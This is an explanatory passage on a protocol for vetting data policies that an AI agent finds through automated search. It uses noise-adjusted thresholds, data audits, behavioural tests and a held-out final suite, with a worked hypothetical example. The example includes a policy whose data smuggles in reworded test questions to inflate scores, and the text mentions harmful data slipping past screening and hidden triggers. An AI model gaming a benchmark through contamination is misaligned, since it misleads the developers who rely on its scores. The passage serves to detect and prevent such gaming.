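Reading 300 examples gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of the data, but only a 26% chance if it affects 0.1%. A separate model can screen all the data, though Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that harmful data can still pass.

Behavioural tests can catch some of what reading misses. A developer should test a model trained on the final mixture with a range of prompts, including some that resemble the training data, to catch harms like those found by Clarke and colleagues and by Dubiński and colleagues. Running the same tests on a model trained on the baseline data shows whether the new data is responsible. The tests take staff time but no extra training runs, because the acceptance stage already produces both models.

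### Thirty policies and three suites

In a hypothetical example, a team wants to replace a data policy that, for simplicity, scores 32.8 on each of the team's three test suites. The suites contain different questions of the same eight kinds. Scores from ten runs of the old policy with new seeds have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the suites are large enough that nearly all this noise comes from the seeds. Before the search, the team writes down every threshold, including a minimum score of 60 on an instruction-following test, where the old policy scores 62.

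An agent then tries 30 policies, with one run each. Their search scores average 33.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold for 30 attempts is 32.8 + 2.93 × 0.3 = 33.7, and five policies reach it. The team audits the data from these five and gives each policy that passes the audit three more training runs. The noise in an average of three runs is 0.3/√3 = 0.17. For four candidates z is 2.23, so the acceptance threshold is 32.8 + 0.4 = 33.2.

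| Policy | Search score | Data audit | Acceptance score | Following instructions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34.4 | Reworded test questions | – | – | Rejected before retraining |
| B | 34.0 | Clean | 33.7 | 62.1 | Chosen |
| C | 33.9 | Clean | 33.0 | 61.7 | Rejected, gain too small |
| D | 33.8 | Clean | 33.8 | 56.4 | Rejected, below the minimum |
| E | 33.7 | Clean | 33.4 | 61.9 | Survives, but scores lower than B |

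Without the protocol, the team would have chosen A. With only the acceptance score, it would have chosen D.

The team reads a sample of B's data, runs its behavioural tests and finds nothing wrong. It then trains B three more times and evaluates it on the final suite, where B averages 33.5. The gain over the old policy is 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.2, which is smaller than the 1.2 points estimated from the search score.

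B's search score of 34.0 was probably too high; its data did not get worse. Noise accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25 variance in search scores, so the shrinkage formula gives B an expected true score of 33.0 + 0.64 × 1.0 = 33.6 before retraining. The acceptance score of 33.7 was probably a little high too, because the team used it to pick the better of two survivors, whereas the final score played no part in choosing B.

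The final suite also includes four benchmarks for other kinds of task, on which B and the old policy tie. The team can therefore claim an improvement only on the eight kinds of task it used in the search. If the team starts a new search to improve the result on those four benchmarks, it needs another final suite.

### Remaining failures and when to do less

The protocol can still approve a bad dataset if all the suites omit the same thing, such as long conversations or languages other than English. It can also miss a well-disguised paraphrase or a harmful behaviour whose trigger nobody thought to test. The comparison of all 30 policies used small models, so the ranking may change at full size.

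The example took 55 training runs: 10 to measure noise, 30 for the search, 12 for acceptance and 3 for the final score. At 26 GPU-hours each, the figure for a small *DataComp-LM* run, the 25 runs beyond the search take 650 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the 3,700 needed for one of that project's large runs. A team choosing data for a large model can easily justify the extra compute, but if the final model is no larger than the ones in the search, the protocol nearly doubles the total.

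Reruns add little when a gain is many times larger than the noise, as with DataMaster's rise from 9% to 49% in arithmetic. They also matter less to a developer who only wants to pick a policy, not publish its score, because the top-scoring policy is usually the best choice if noise is the only problem. Preventing the agent from accessing the scorer and setting aside one untouched suite require no extra training during the search, so even a small project can do both.
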